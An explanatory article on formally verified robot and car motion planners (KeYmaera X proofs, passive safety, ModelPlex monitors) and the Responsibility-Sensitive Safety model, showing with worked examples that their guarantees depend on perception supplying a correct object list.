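# Formally verified motion planners and driving safety models that assume correct perception

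## What the planner is told and what a proof about it covers

A formally verified motion planner is a program that decides how a car or robot should move and comes with a mathematical proof that its decisions will not cause a stated kind of collision. For example, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a family of robot controllers avoids obstacles. A driving safety model is a set of formulas that defines which manoeuvres count as safe, whichever planner proposes them. The best-known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Both planners and safety models start from a description of the surroundings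 that other software has prepared, rather than from camera images or radar echoes, and the proofs hold only if this description is right, or wrong by no more than a stated amount.

A car travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 10) = 45 metres to stop. Suppose its engineers have proved that the planner always starts braking early enough to stop short of every obstacle on its list. A mattress has fallen off a truck and lies in the lane. The cameras capture it, but the detection software finds no good match and doesn't list it, so the planner holds its speed and the car hits the mattress. The proof is still correct, because it covers only listed obstacles, and the car stayed clear of all of those.

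### Sense, plan, act

Engineers usually divide an automated driving system into three stages. The first, perception, turns data from maps, cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the surroundings. The planner uses that description to choose a manoeuvre. The last stage turns the manoeuvre into steering, throttle and braking.

Perception passes the planner a description called the object list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it the sensing state and describe its contents in unusual detail. The static entries are lanes, physical edges of the road, speed limits, right-of-way rules, and things that block the view, such as a fence that hides part of a merging road. The dynamic entries are vehicles and pedestrians, each with a bounding box, a speed and an acceleration, along with traffic lights, cones at roadworks, temporary signs and police activity.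 There is also an entry for "other obstacles", and the paper's examples include the mattress off the truck.

The planner is a function π from road states to driving commands. A proof about the planner shows that π(*s*) is a safe command when the true state of the road is *s*. The car, however, carries out π(*ŝ*(*x*)), where *ŝ*(*x*) is the state that perception computes from the raw sensor and map data *x*. If *ŝ*(*x*) equals *s*, the proof applies to what the car does. If the two differ, the proof shows only that the command would be safe if the road were in state *ŝ*(*x*).

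According to its documentation, Intel's open-source version of RSS takes a list of objects and pairs the car with each one. It checks every pair for a dangerous distance and merges the results into one set of limits on the car's acceleration. If an object is missing from the list, the program doesn't check the distance to it or limit the car's acceleration because of it. Whoever installs the library has to convert sensor data into the object list, and Intel considers how to get "good enough" sensor data outside the scope of RSS.

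Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* places safety checks beside the planner and lets them overrule it. Engineers call this arrangement doer-checker. The checks protect against dangerous proposals from the planner, even if nobody has verified it. They protect much less against perception failures, because the planner and the checker both use the world model from the same sensing subsystem. If perception fails to record an object, such as a mattress, the object is likely to be absent for both.

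### What formal verification does

Formal verification needs a model, a property and a proof. The model is a mathematical description of the system and whatever it interacts with, including how fast the car can brake, how long it takes to react and how an obstacle may move. The property is a precise statement that should hold in every run of the model, and the proof shows that it does.

In a simple model, a car moves at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and can brake at a constant rate *b*. The property to prove is that the car never reaches the obstacle while moving. Braking to a stop from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so a planner that begins to brake while *d* is still larger than that will always stop in time. The algebra is the same for any speed, distance and braking rate, so one proof covers infinitely many cases. Models of real vehicles add reaction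 delays, curved paths and obstacles that may or may not slow down, and researchers then use a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the reasoning.

Testing checks one case at a time, so it can reveal a fault but cannot establish that none remain. Mitsch and colleagues contrast a test of a particular robot at a top speed of 2 m/s with a proof, which can cover every speed up to *V* for any choice of *V*.

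Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how severely testing is limited when accidents are rare. Suppose a car has an accident with probability *p* in each hour of driving, independently of the other hours. The chance that it drives 1/*p* hours without an accident is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*). They show that this is at least e⁻², about 13.5 percent, and for small *p* it is close to 37 percent. A car that has one fatal accident per million hours, their figure for human drivers, therefore has better than a one-in-three chance of finishing a million-hour test without one. Their target is a thousand times stricter, one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 30 billion miles of driving, and they argue that the test would have to start again after a change to a single line of planning code.

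A proof avoids this arithmetic because it does not rely on a sample. But it covers only the model and does not show that the model resembles the road. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their proofs establish that collisions never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model".

Proofs have mostly begun at the object list, one stage after perception, because a property must be written as a formula before it can be proved. "The car stops before it reaches the obstacle" translates readily into a formula about positions and speeds. Nobody has a formula that specifies which arrangements of pixels depict a mattress, so "the car notices the mattress" can't yet be written as a property to prove.

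### The conditional guarantee

A result of this kind guarantees that a particular kind of collision won't happen if certain assumptions hold. Some papers state the assumption about perception mathematically. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) contains a safety theorem for a system whose perception always returns the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) assumes a set *R* of safe states, a perfect observer *h*\* and a controller *g*\* such that whenever the system is in a state *x* in *R*, the next state, *f*(*x*, *g*\*(*h*\*(*x*))), is also in *R*. The same paper calls it common practice to design a controller as if its perception were at least asymptotically correct, meaning that the estimate converges to the true state over time. Both papers use perfect perception as a baseline for studying imperfect perception.

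Someone offered a conditional guarantee should ask whether the proof is valid, whether its assumptions hold on the road, and whether the proved property is the one that matters. People often use "verified" without distinguishing these questions.

When a computer has checked a proof, its reasoning is the least worrying part. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the most thorough proofs of any software, tell doubtful readers to worry about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, that the hardware works as advertised, and that the start-up code has left memory in a proper state. The developers reasonably regard the list as an achievement, because a sceptic can examine a handful of specific claims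 instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

A planner proof brings the same benefit, but the assumptions it lists are less likely to hold. Processors rarely get their arithmetic wrong, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say no reasonable set of sensors can be expected to deliver an object list that matches the road exactly. Taken literally, the assumption of perfect perception is therefore false on most drives, so it matters how large the errors are and whether they affect what the car does.

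The difficulty is older than self-driving cars. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened an essay on program verification with this episode (Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*). He argued that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the alarm, because a proof connects a program to a model, and the designers' model did not include the moon. Smith also held that there was no theory at all of the relation between a model and the world. For driving, that now seems too bleak, since engineers can at least measure how often an object list is wrong. But such a measurement is statistical evidence, and a proof about the planner does not make it more certain.

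Choosing the property to prove takes as much care as choosing the assumptions. Nobody can prove that a car will never be in a collision, because a car hemmed in by traffic cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, and a parked car cannot prevent another from hitting it. Researchers therefore prove weaker properties, and they do not all prove the same one. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot never collides with stationary obstacles. For moving obstacles, their basic property is passive safety, which means that the robot is never in motion when it touches one. They point out that passive safety allows a robot to stop where others cannot avoid it, and they also prove a stricter version that leaves other road users enough room to brake.

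RSS aims to guarantee that the car is never to blame for an accident, using a definition of "cause" set out in its formulas. A planner could fully satisfy RSS and still run someone over. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian faces a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already inside the safe distance, and the car hits them, the car is not responsible. Many drivers and courts would accept that verdict, but a passenger told only that the car was "provably safe" might have thought it would never hit anyone.

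In the mattress case, the proof was valid and the property was sensible, but the assumption that the list was complete was false.

### Four ways for the list to be wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues name four kinds of perception error. A miss is a real object absent from the list. A ghost is a listed object that does not exist. A measurement error gives a real object the wrong position, size or speed. A semantic error gives a detected object the wrong meaning, such as classifying a red traffic light as green.

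*Check Your Blind Spots* (Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a type of planner in which each listed object requires a certain strength of braking and the planner applies the strongest. Missing an object can therefore never strengthen the braking, and adding a ghost object can never weaken it. In the paper's illustration, the planner brakes moderately for a vehicle ahead when it should brake hard for a nearer, undetected vehicle that is cutting into the lane. If the undetected vehicle had been far off to one side, missing it would not have changed the braking. This makes a count of perception errors a poor guide to danger unless it separates the errors that change the car's behaviour from those that do not.

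The RSS paper similarly reserves the term safety-critical for a miss that makes a dangerous situation look safe, or a ghost that makes a safe situation look dangerous. A ghost can cause a crash if it makes the car brake hard at speed with another car close behind.

The size of a measurement error alone is a poor guide to its effect on driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must start braking immediately at 3 m/s² or more, but if the vehicle is at the side of the road, the car need not brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, an error of about 3 percent of the distance, which many sensor specifications would accept. The four kinds of error can also overlap, as they do here, where a small error in position is also an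 error about which lane the vehicle is in.

All of these errors can occur when nothing is broken, and the car industry's standards treat them separately from breakdowns. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed radar or a bug in the braking software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults, because the system's design or capabilities were not good enough for the situation. Its first example of a cause is the inability to perceive the environment correctly (ISO, 2022). One of its illustrations is a ghost, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

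If the mattress had been missing from the planner's object list because a camera had lost power, ISO 26262 would cover the case. ISO 21448 applies here because the cameras worked but the detector did not recognise the mattress. ISO 21448 also covers unexpected behaviour by a decision-making algorithm. A planner proof is meant to remove that hazard, but does so only when the object list is correct.

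## How collision avoidance is proved with KeYmaera and KeYmaera X

Planning software makes decisions a fraction of a second apart, and the vehicle keeps moving between them. A proof of collision avoidance has to cover that motion too, because a command that is harmless when issued may bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle before the planner runs again. Engineers call a system that combines separate decisions with continuous motion a hybrid system. KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, are theorem provers for hybrid systems. They use differential dynamic logic, a language for stating and proving facts about programs that control moving bodies.

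### Programs that contain motion

In differential dynamic logic, a single program describes the robot's software, the robot's movement and whatever the obstacles do. Mitsch and colleagues build their programs from seven operations.

| Notation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | gives x the value e | set the acceleration to full braking |
| `x := *` | gives x an arbitrary value | an obstacle picks any velocity |
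| `?F` | abandons the run unless F is true | check that the distance is large enough |
| `α; β` | runs α, then β | choose an acceleration, then a steering angle |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β | brake or accelerate |
| `α*` | repeats α any number of times | go through one control cycle after another |
| `x′ = e & Q` | lets x change at rate e for as long as Q stays true | the robot moves until its next decision is due |

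Arbitrary assignment and the test are often used together. The program `a := *; ?(a ≤ A)` gives the acceleration any value and then discards the runs in which that value exceeds *A*, so the remaining runs cover every acceleration up to the limit. A program of this kind can model a pedestrian who may or may not slow down, and a proof about it must cover every possibility.

A safety theorem has the form `F → [α]G`, which means that if F is true at the start, G is true after every run of α. The formula `⟨α⟩G` means only that at least one run of α ends with G true.

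Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a deliberately crude car. It moves along a line, and its position *p* must stay above zero. Its software can set any velocity *v* with immediate effect, but up to *T* seconds may pass before the software runs again. One cycle looks like this:

`v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T`

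The software picks a velocity, and the test rules out any that would bring the car's position *p* to zero within *T* seconds. The clock *t* then starts from zero, and the car moves for at most *T* seconds. The theorem is that if *p* and *T* are positive at the start, *p* is still positive after any number of cycles. The proof is by induction. The position is positive at the start, and every cycle keeps it positive because the velocity is constant, so if *p* is positive when a cycle begins and would be positive after *T* seconds, it is positive in between. A condition that every cycle preserves is called an invariant, and finding the right one is usually the hard part of the proof.

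The program does not specify how the software computes *v*, so the proof covers every planner whose *v* passes the test, whether the planner is a few lines of code or a neural network.

### Static safety

The robot in Mitsch and colleagues' proofs is a wheeled vehicle that drives forwards along circular arcs. It can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *b*, and it makes a new decision at least every *ε* seconds. The model treats the robot as a point and enlarges the obstacles to compensate. The planner, which the paper calls the controller, follows the dynamic window algorithm, a robotics method from 1997. It first discards every combination of speed and curve from which the robot could not stop in time, then picks the most useful of the rest. The proof needs only the first step, because if all the remaining options are safe, the robot can take any of them safely.

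In the first model (Model 1 in the 2016 version of the paper, Model 2 in the 2017 journal version), the obstacles stand still. The controller has three options in each cycle. It may brake at full power at any time, and if the robot is already stationary, it may stay where it is. It may also accelerate at *A* along a new curve, but only if the distance to the obstacle is greater than

*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*).

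This last condition is called *safe* in the model. Its first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its present speed *v*. The second allows for the delay before the controller can change its decision. In the worst case the robot accelerates for the whole of *ε*, covering *Aε*²/2 + *εv*, and then has to brake from a higher speed, which is why the bracket contains *A*/*b* as well as 1. The 1997 algorithm had only the first term, since it assumed the robot could react instantly. For a robot moving at 10 m/s with *b* = 5 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and *ε* = 0.2 s, the original rule requires 10 metres and the proved rule about 12.9.

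The invariant, which is simpler than *safe*, is that the distance to the obstacle is always greater than *v*²/(2*b*), so the robot can always stop in time. KeYmaera X splits the proof into three parts. First, the invariant has to hold at the start, when the robot is stationary and not touching anything. Second, it has to imply that the robot doesn't collide, which it does because a distance greater than *v*²/(2*b*) is greater than zero. Third, one cycle has to preserve it, whichever option the controller takes. Staying put changes nothing. Braking uses up some of the distance but shortens the remaining stopping distance by the same amount. Accelerating is the dangerous option, so *safe* requires just enough room for the invariant to hold again at the end of the cycle.

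This argument treats the path as a straight line, but the robot drives in curves. Describing a curve with sines and cosines would require a kind of arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general. Mitsch and colleagues instead represent the robot's direction as an arrow that rotates at a given rate. They then prove that the robot stays inside a square that surrounds its starting point and grows as the robot drives. This leaves only inequalities between real numbers, which a procedure called quantifier elimination can decide.

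The square makes the robot somewhat less efficient. The controller measures distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so an obstacle on the diagonal has to be up to √2 times as far away as the distance in the formula. A robot making a tight turn may also have to brake for an obstacle it would never have come near. The journal version adds a model for sharp turns that measures the distance to the curve.

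### Passive safety

In the second model (Model 2, or Model 3 in the journal version), obstacles can move. Before each of the robot's decisions, an obstacle may instantly switch to any direction and any speed up to a known maximum *V*. For such obstacles, the theorem guarantees only passive safety, meaning that the robot's distance to the obstacle is greater than zero whenever the robot is moving.

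The controller has the same three options as before, but it may now accelerate only if the distance is greater than

*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*)).

The table shows this calculation for a robot moving at 10 m/s and an obstacle that can move at 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace. The brakes, acceleration and reaction time are the same as before. The last two rows split the product in the formula.

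| Part of the formula | What happens during it | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *v*²/(2*b*) | the robot brakes to a stop from its present speed | 10.00 |
| *Vv*/*b* | the obstacle approaches during those 2 seconds of braking | 4.00 |
| *Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*) | the robot accelerates and the obstacle approaches until the next decision | 2.44 |
| (*A*/*b*) × the previous row | the robot brakes off the speed it has just gained, and the obstacle keeps coming | 0.98 |
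| Total | | 17.42 |

The invariant is that, while the robot is moving, the distance exceeds *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*, which is 14 metres at 10 m/s. Suppose the robot is travelling at that speed, just over 17.42 metres from a pedestrian, and accelerates. After 0.2 seconds it has covered 2.04 metres and the pedestrian, walking straight at it, has covered 0.4, so they are just over 14.98 metres apart. The robot is now moving at 10.4 m/s, and the invariant requires 14.98 metres at that speed. The invariant barely holds, so the robot can still brake in time.

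Braking also preserves the invariant. If the robot is just over 14 metres away and brakes for 0.2 seconds, it slows to 9 m/s and the gap shrinks by 2.3 metres to just over 11.7 metres. The invariant requires 11.7 metres at that speed. The proof covers all speeds, braking strengths and reaction times at once, on curves as well as straight lines.

The model is stricter than necessary because its controller considers only full acceleration and full braking. In a refined version, the controller may pick any acceleration in between and test that value. The same robot can then hold a steady speed at any distance above 16.4 metres, though it still needs 17.4 metres to accelerate fully.

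KeYmaera X checks the passive-safety theorem in 268 seconds on a 2.4 GHz processor, including 229 seconds of quantifier elimination. The proof takes 51,956 internal steps, guided by 12 lines of hints from the researchers. Mitsch and colleagues reported all their proofs in KeYmaera in the 2016 version. For the journal version, they redid all but one in KeYmaera X, whose soundness depends on a much smaller core of code than KeYmaera's. The remaining theorem, about passive safety among any number of obstacles at once, needs an extension of the logic with a quantifier over obstacles, which KeYmaera X did not support at the time.

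### Where perception enters the proof

The controller gets information about obstacles from one instruction, `o := (*, *)`, which sets the obstacle's position *o* to an arbitrary point in the plane. The theorem therefore has to hold wherever the obstacle may be and whichever obstacle is chosen, including the nearest. Mitsch and colleagues note that a real controller would instead use a loop to test each obstacle in turn.

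The controller evaluates *safe* using the same variable *o* that the theorem uses to define a collision, so in every run of the program the controller has the obstacle's true position. The same is true of the robot's own position and speed. The proof therefore assumes that the controller has the correct current positions of obstacles, though it assumes almost nothing about where they are or what they will do next.

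The assumption is easier to see in the theorem for any number of obstacles, where *safe* begins "for every obstacle *i*" and covers all the obstacles in the model. A car can check only the obstacles on its object list, so if the mattress is missing from the list, the car hasn't met the theorem's condition. Other models in the paper separate the robot's measured position and speed from the true values and bound the difference, but they still assume the controller can test every obstacle.

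The proof also assumes that obstacles move no faster than *V*. A bound of 2 m/s is too low for cyclists, but using a cyclist's speed for every obstacle makes the controller slow among pedestrians. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting the bound according to the kind of obstacle where suitable sensors are available. This gives a tighter margin, but the proof then depends on perception classifying the obstacle correctly.

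### What passive safety leaves out

Passive safety allows a robot to stop where others may be unable to avoid hitting it, such as on a railway crossing. The stricter *passive friendly safety* also leaves others room to brake. It adds *V*²/(2*bₒ*) + *τV* to the distance, where *bₒ* is the obstacle's braking capability and *τ* its reaction time. If the walker in the example takes a second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², this adds 3 metres, so the robot needs 20.4 metres instead of 17.4.

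The theorem for this variant uses both kinds of bracket to state that every run of the robot leaves the obstacle the required space, and that at least one run of the obstacle then ends with the obstacle stationary and no collision. The obstacle keeps its direction, so the robot cannot rely on it to swerve. The theorem guarantees only that the obstacle *can* stop, so a driver looking at a phone may still hit the robot.

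Passive safety also requires a robot to watch in every direction. If someone walks close behind it, it has to stop, even when driving on would increase the distance. *Passive orientation safety* limits the robot's responsibility to its field of view, which suits roads, where drivers are mainly responsible for what is ahead. But the robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its curve, because an obstacle may be just outside that area. Drivers know this as the rule that they should be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear.

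This variant comes closest to modeling the limits of perception. The variable *Visible* records whether the robot could see an obstacle when it chose its curve. The theorem allows a collision if the obstacle was not visible and the robot stayed inside its field of view. Mitsch and colleagues intend this to cover an obstacle that comes from outside that field. But the program gives *Visible* an arbitrary value and does not connect it to the obstacle's position, and they note that an implementation does not have to compute the variable separately, because sensors report only the obstacles they can see. Read literally, the model therefore counts an undetected mattress straight ahead as an invisible obstacle, and a robot that drives into it has not violated the proved property. Under plain passive safety, the same crash would violate the property, and the theorem would not apply because its assumption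 about *o* was false.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these definitions. To show that their conditions aren't too strict to be useful, Mitsch and colleagues also prove that the robot can reach a waypoint on an empty lane and get across an intersection that another vehicle is crossing. The second proof assumes that the other vehicle maintains a minimum speed, because a vehicle that stopped in the intersection could block the robot forever.

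### ModelPlex: checking the model while driving

All these theorems apply to a real robot only if it fits the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that tests the fit continually while the robot is running.

ModelPlex derives a formula from a verified hybrid program, proves the formula correct, and produces it in a form that a computer can evaluate in every cycle. The formula relates the values before the controller runs to the values afterwards, which are marked with a plus sign. For Prebet and colleagues' crude car model, it requires that the controller has left the position unchanged (*p*⁺ = *p*), picked a velocity that passes the test (*p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0), and reset the clock (*t*⁺ = 0). If the formula is true, the software has done something that the verified program could also have done, so the proof covers it without anyone having to inspect the software.

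The formula for passive safety follows the same pattern. The obstacle's measured speed must be at most *V*, and the decision must match one of the controller's three options. If the decision is to accelerate, the distance to the obstacle must exceed the threshold for the current speed, which is 17.4 metres in the example. The monitor sits between the controller and the brakes, motor and steering. When the formula is false, the monitor blocks the command and triggers a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

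Another type of monitor checks the surroundings as well as the commands. It compares successive sensor readings and tests whether the model can explain the change between them. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes a violation as recoverable if its cause has had no permanent physical effect, as when the monitor discards a bad command before it reaches the brakes. A violation in the surroundings, such as an obstacle moving faster than *V*, is harder to correct because the motion has already happened. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback starts early enough only if the difference between the real and modelled motion is bounded. Without that bound, the monitor still detects the deviation at the next reading, but the fallback is only a best effort.

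Monitors of this second type can catch some perception errors. In a model that follows one obstacle over time with *V* = 2 m/s, the obstacle can't be 5 metres from where it was 0.2 seconds ago, so a reading that puts it there triggers an alarm. But if a mattress on the road is missing from both readings, the monitor raises no alarm, because two empty stretches of road are consistent with the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a runtime monitor is valid only if the representations that feed it are correct. ModelPlex connects a proof to unverified planning software well, but how well it connects the proof to the actual road depends on the sensor readings.

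### Verified cruise control and learned controllers

Passive safety suits a robot among pedestrians better than a car in traffic. With the brakes, acceleration and reaction time of the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s would have to stay 287 metres behind another whose top speed is also 30 m/s, because the model allows the car in front to turn round instantly and come back at full speed. Proofs for road traffic therefore assume more about other drivers. In 2011, Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor used KeYmaera to verify an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Their proof covers any number of cars on a motorway, including cars that join a lane, and assumes limits on how hard each car can brake and accelerate.

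A related model from 2025, Prebet and colleagues' main one, has two cars in a single lane, neither of which can reverse. The front car may brake at any moment, up to a known maximum. The rear car is guaranteed only a weaker minimum braking force, and may accelerate only if both cars could then brake to a stop without touching. If both are doing 30 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 5 m/s² and the front car at up to 8 m/s², the required gap is about 42 metres between bumpers, down from 287. About 188 metres of that reduction come from assuming that the front car cannot drive back towards the rear car, and the other 56 or so from assuming that the front car needs at least 56 metres to stop. The theorem no longer applies if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops in five metres.

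That model is used to verify a neural network that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues derive a ModelPlex formula from the proof and describe three uses for it. A monitor can replace an unsafe choice with a fallback. A shield can pick the network's highest-ranked option among those that satisfy the formula. Alternatively, a tool called NCubeV can search every situation that the invariant permits for one in which the network would make an unsafe choice. If it finds none, the network can drive indefinitely without a monitor, and the two cars will not collide.

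When they ran this search on a network they had trained by trial and error in a simulator, it found many such situations, 538 of which led to crashes in the simulator's default traffic. In at least one, braking would have prevented the crash. A second network, meant as an improvement, was also unsafe. The search is valuable because it finds failures that a test drive could easily miss. But the network receives the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars as numbers, and the theorem applies to the true values. A learned controller that has passed the search therefore still needs a correct object list, just as a hand-written one does.

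The project also ran into a mismatch unrelated to perception. The simulator's standard "brake" command lowers a car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. The proof did not hold for this command, so Prebet and colleagues had to train their own networks with one that actually brakes.

Other researchers verify each manoeuvre during the drive instead of proving a general theorem beforehand. In 2020, Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues described an online method based on reachability, which means calculating everywhere a vehicle could get to within a given time. For each road user on the object list, the software computes the area it could occupy in the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules. The car carries out a planned manoeuvre only if it stays clear of all these areas and can be followed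 by an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. If the software can't verify a new plan in time, the car carries out the last verified emergency manoeuvre. The calculation adapts to the actual scene, so it can be less cautious than a formula for the worst case. However, the software computes no area for an object that isn't on the list.

Proofs about the software that makes a car follow a chosen path do not establish that the path itself is safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X and runtime monitoring to a component of Autoware, an open-source driving system. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019) extends its proof down to machine code. It proves that the robot follows a given path within a stated tolerance and obeys given speed limits. Avoiding collisions then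 depends on correct waypoints and speed limits, which a person or another program has to choose by observing the road.

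## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines a safe distance and proves it sufficient

Other traffic can hit even a carefully driven car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that avoiding this risk entirely would mean staying in the parking lot. People drive anyway because they make reasonable assumptions about one another. Under tort law, each driver has a duty of care, which requires taking reasonable care not to harm others. RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into formulas.

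That interpretation has to match how people judge fault, and it has to let a car drive normally. A rule that a lane change must never make anyone else slow down would be careful, but a car that obeyed it would block traffic. Engineers must also be able to check compliance from the present situation alone, without tracing how a harmless-looking action might lead to a blameworthy accident much later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five common-sense rules:

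1. Never run into the back of another car.
2. Leave others enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Having priority does not entitle you to force your way through.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

### The distance behind another car

The formula for the first rule covers two cars in a single lane, neither of which reverses. It uses their speeds, *v* for the rear car and *u* for the front car, and four parameters. The rear car needs up to *ρ* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. Afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car never brakes harder than *B*. The safe distance is

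*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. The rear car accelerates for half a second, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after another 44.1 metres. It travels 54.35 metres in total, 29.35 more than the front car, so the safe distance is about 29.4 metres.

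This calculation compares only the places where the cars stop, and they could collide before then. The proof rules this out by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the front car was faster at first, the gap grew until their speeds matched. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula makes it large enough at both. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the possible cases and calls the assumption that *b* is smaller than *B* crucial. In the original paper, the inequality appears in the proof but not in the stated result.

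### The proper response and the inductive proof

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance between two cars is less than the safe distance. The rear car must then carry out the "proper response". For the first *ρ* seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder for as long as the situation stays dangerous. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not drive off.

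Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. Their proof is by induction over a series of moments at which the situation is not dangerous. The first is the moment the rear car sets off, since it may not set off in a dangerous situation. For each later moment, the induction hypothesis is that the cars have not collided so far. If the situation never becomes dangerous after that moment, the cars never collide, because the gap has to become smaller than the safe distance before it can disappear.

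If the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that instant equals the safe distance, which is enough for the rear car to use up its response time, brake and stop. If the gap becomes safe again before the rear car stops, that is the next moment in the series. Otherwise the rear car stops, and the next moment is when it drives off, which it may do only once the danger has passed. The cars do not touch in either case, so the argument can be repeated from the next moment.

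The response time begins when the real gap becomes too small, even if the software detects this later. The half-second in the example therefore has to cover the camera exposure, the computation that updates the object list, the planner's decision and the delay in the brakes. If all this takes 0.1 seconds longer, the safe distance grows by about 3 metres.

### From one lane to the whole road

When two cars drive towards each other, both have to brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each travels during the response time. With the example's parameters, each car needs 54.35 metres, so the safe distance is 108.7 metres. RSS lets the car on its proper side of the road brake more gently than the car on the wrong side, which makes the safe distance longer.

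RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It allows for both cars drifting towards each other during the response time and then straightening out, and it includes a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. RSS measures all positions relative to the lane, so a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways.

Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other and the sideways distance also becomes unsafe, the drifting car has to straighten out. If one car follows another in the same lane, they are already too close sideways, so the rear car has to brake when the lengthwise distance also becomes unsafe.

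At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other road. A driver approaching on green must still brake, if there is enough distance, for a car that has run out of room to leave the junction and is stuck there when its light turns red. RSS treats pedestrians like cars, with different parameters. Someone standing in a residential street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then stop at the same rate, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a 50-centimetre radius around them. In the passive-safety model of Mitsch and colleagues, by contrast, a pedestrian may keep walking at the robot until it has stopped. RSS can allow smaller gaps because it assumes the pedestrian will react too.

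A car can work out its proper response to each road user separately, as Intel's software does, because the RSS definitions never require conflicting responses. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car between that vehicle and braking traffic would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The fifth rule applies when another driver fails to respond properly. The car must then take evasive action, such as swerving or braking harder, if doing so would prevent the crash and is compatible with its proper response to everyone else.

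Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive from these definitions that no collisions can occur if all road users respond properly, a corollary they call "Utopia is possible".

### Blame, and the assumptions about other drivers

That corollary has little bearing on a single RSS car among human drivers. For such a car, the guarantee concerns only blame, which RSS assigns to any road user in the collision who did not respond properly. Hasuo compares RSS to a contract in which each car must behave responsibly because the other cars' safety proofs assume that it does. He considers a world without accidents unrealistic, since human drivers will break the contract, but he thinks RSS can help settle who is liable when they do.

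The parameters are assumptions about other drivers too. The table shows how the safe distance in the example changes with them.

| Assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Original values | 29.4 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 34.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 40.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 44.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 54.4 m |

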